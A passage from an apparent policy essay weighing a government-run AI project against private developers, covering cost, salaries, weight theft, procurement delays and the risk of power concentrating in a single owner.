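A public project would also be extremely expensive. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme each cost about 0.4% of the American economy per year, equivalent to around $100 billion today. Anthropic's reported cloud commitments alone come to roughly half that each year. Forethought expects a single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Private investors now pay these costs. Under public ownership, Congress would have to approve the spending every year or find a way to sell the model's services.

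Pay would be another problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the maximum for most government workers, and senior researchers receive at least five times as much. One of the best reasons to use a private operator is that it can avoid the civil service pay scale. But the government would still pay the salaries, and a nonprofit operator could not offer shares that might make an employee rich.

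AI models are much easier to copy than warheads. A thief who copies a model's weights can make as many more copies as they like, and the owner still has the original, so nothing is visibly missing as it would be after the theft of a plutonium pit. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that companies may be unable to keep out determined foreign states without government help, so public ownership might improve security, but ownership alone would not recover a stolen copy.

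Warheads also have only one lawful customer, whereas hospitals, schools and small businesses use advanced AI. A public laboratory would have to decide what millions of people could use the AI for, which Los Alamos has never had to do. Chessen and Martell prefer an open, civilian programme like Apollo because they think a country benefits most from AI when its use spreads through the whole economy. A secret project would slow that spread and make the public more suspicious. Hart and colleagues would add that private firms usually have more reason to innovate, which matters more for a product with thousands of uses than for warheads.

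Government procurement may be too slow. New FFRDCs have recently taken about 18 months to set up, according to the Federation, and a model can be out of date within a year. Four of the workshop's eleven participants thought AIR-10 might arrive before the government could organise a project. Buying or taking over an existing developer would save time, but only if its researchers agreed to stay.

### The danger of a single owner

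The most serious objection is that one owner of advanced AI could have too much power. In a democracy, a leader who wants to ignore the law usually needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police officers and intelligence analysts. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate much of their work and make a coup easier. He also notes that only a few leaders in Congress knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. A secret AI project could escape public control in the same way, and AI is far more versatile than nuclear weapons.

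People who favour nationalisation reply that power is already too concentrated. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs should not control something so dangerous. The founders' control of Anthropic partly supports this argument, but a government can still regulate or prosecute the company. If the government owned the only advanced developer, the same leaders would control both the technology and the agencies meant to restrain its owner. Bostrom prefers to keep companies and governments separate partly so that each can block the other.

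Another reply is that a single project would have time to be careful. Forethought argues that a developer without close rivals could pause for months if its systems became dangerous. A single project would also prevent the unilateralist's curse in participating countries, because the most optimistic company could no longer release a model alone. This is probably the best argument for a monopoly, but it assumes the project would use its lead to slow down. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against government control altogether and describes safety as one of several reasons people give for it whenever a powerful technology appears.

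Forethought proposes dividing control among countries to guard against dictatorship. The project's encrypted weights would be split so that no government could use them alone, and the rules would forbid training the model to be loyal to any one person or country. These checks are stronger than a promise from a single government. But half the computers would be in the United States, and Forethought admits that splitting the weights may not be technically feasible. A country that had already copied the complete model could also ignore the other members' votes.

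Dividing control among countries would not make it democratic for everyone else either. Bostrom notes that a purely American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). An American project scores about 0.96 even if every American has an equal say. Worldwide share ownership is only slightly more equal, at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, and poor people would still have almost no votes.

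A government could run one public laboratory and leave the other developers private. The state would not have a monopoly, and officials would gain first-hand experience of building and testing advanced models. But the public laboratory would still have rivals, so this arrangement would not allow the long pause in development that makes a single project attractive.
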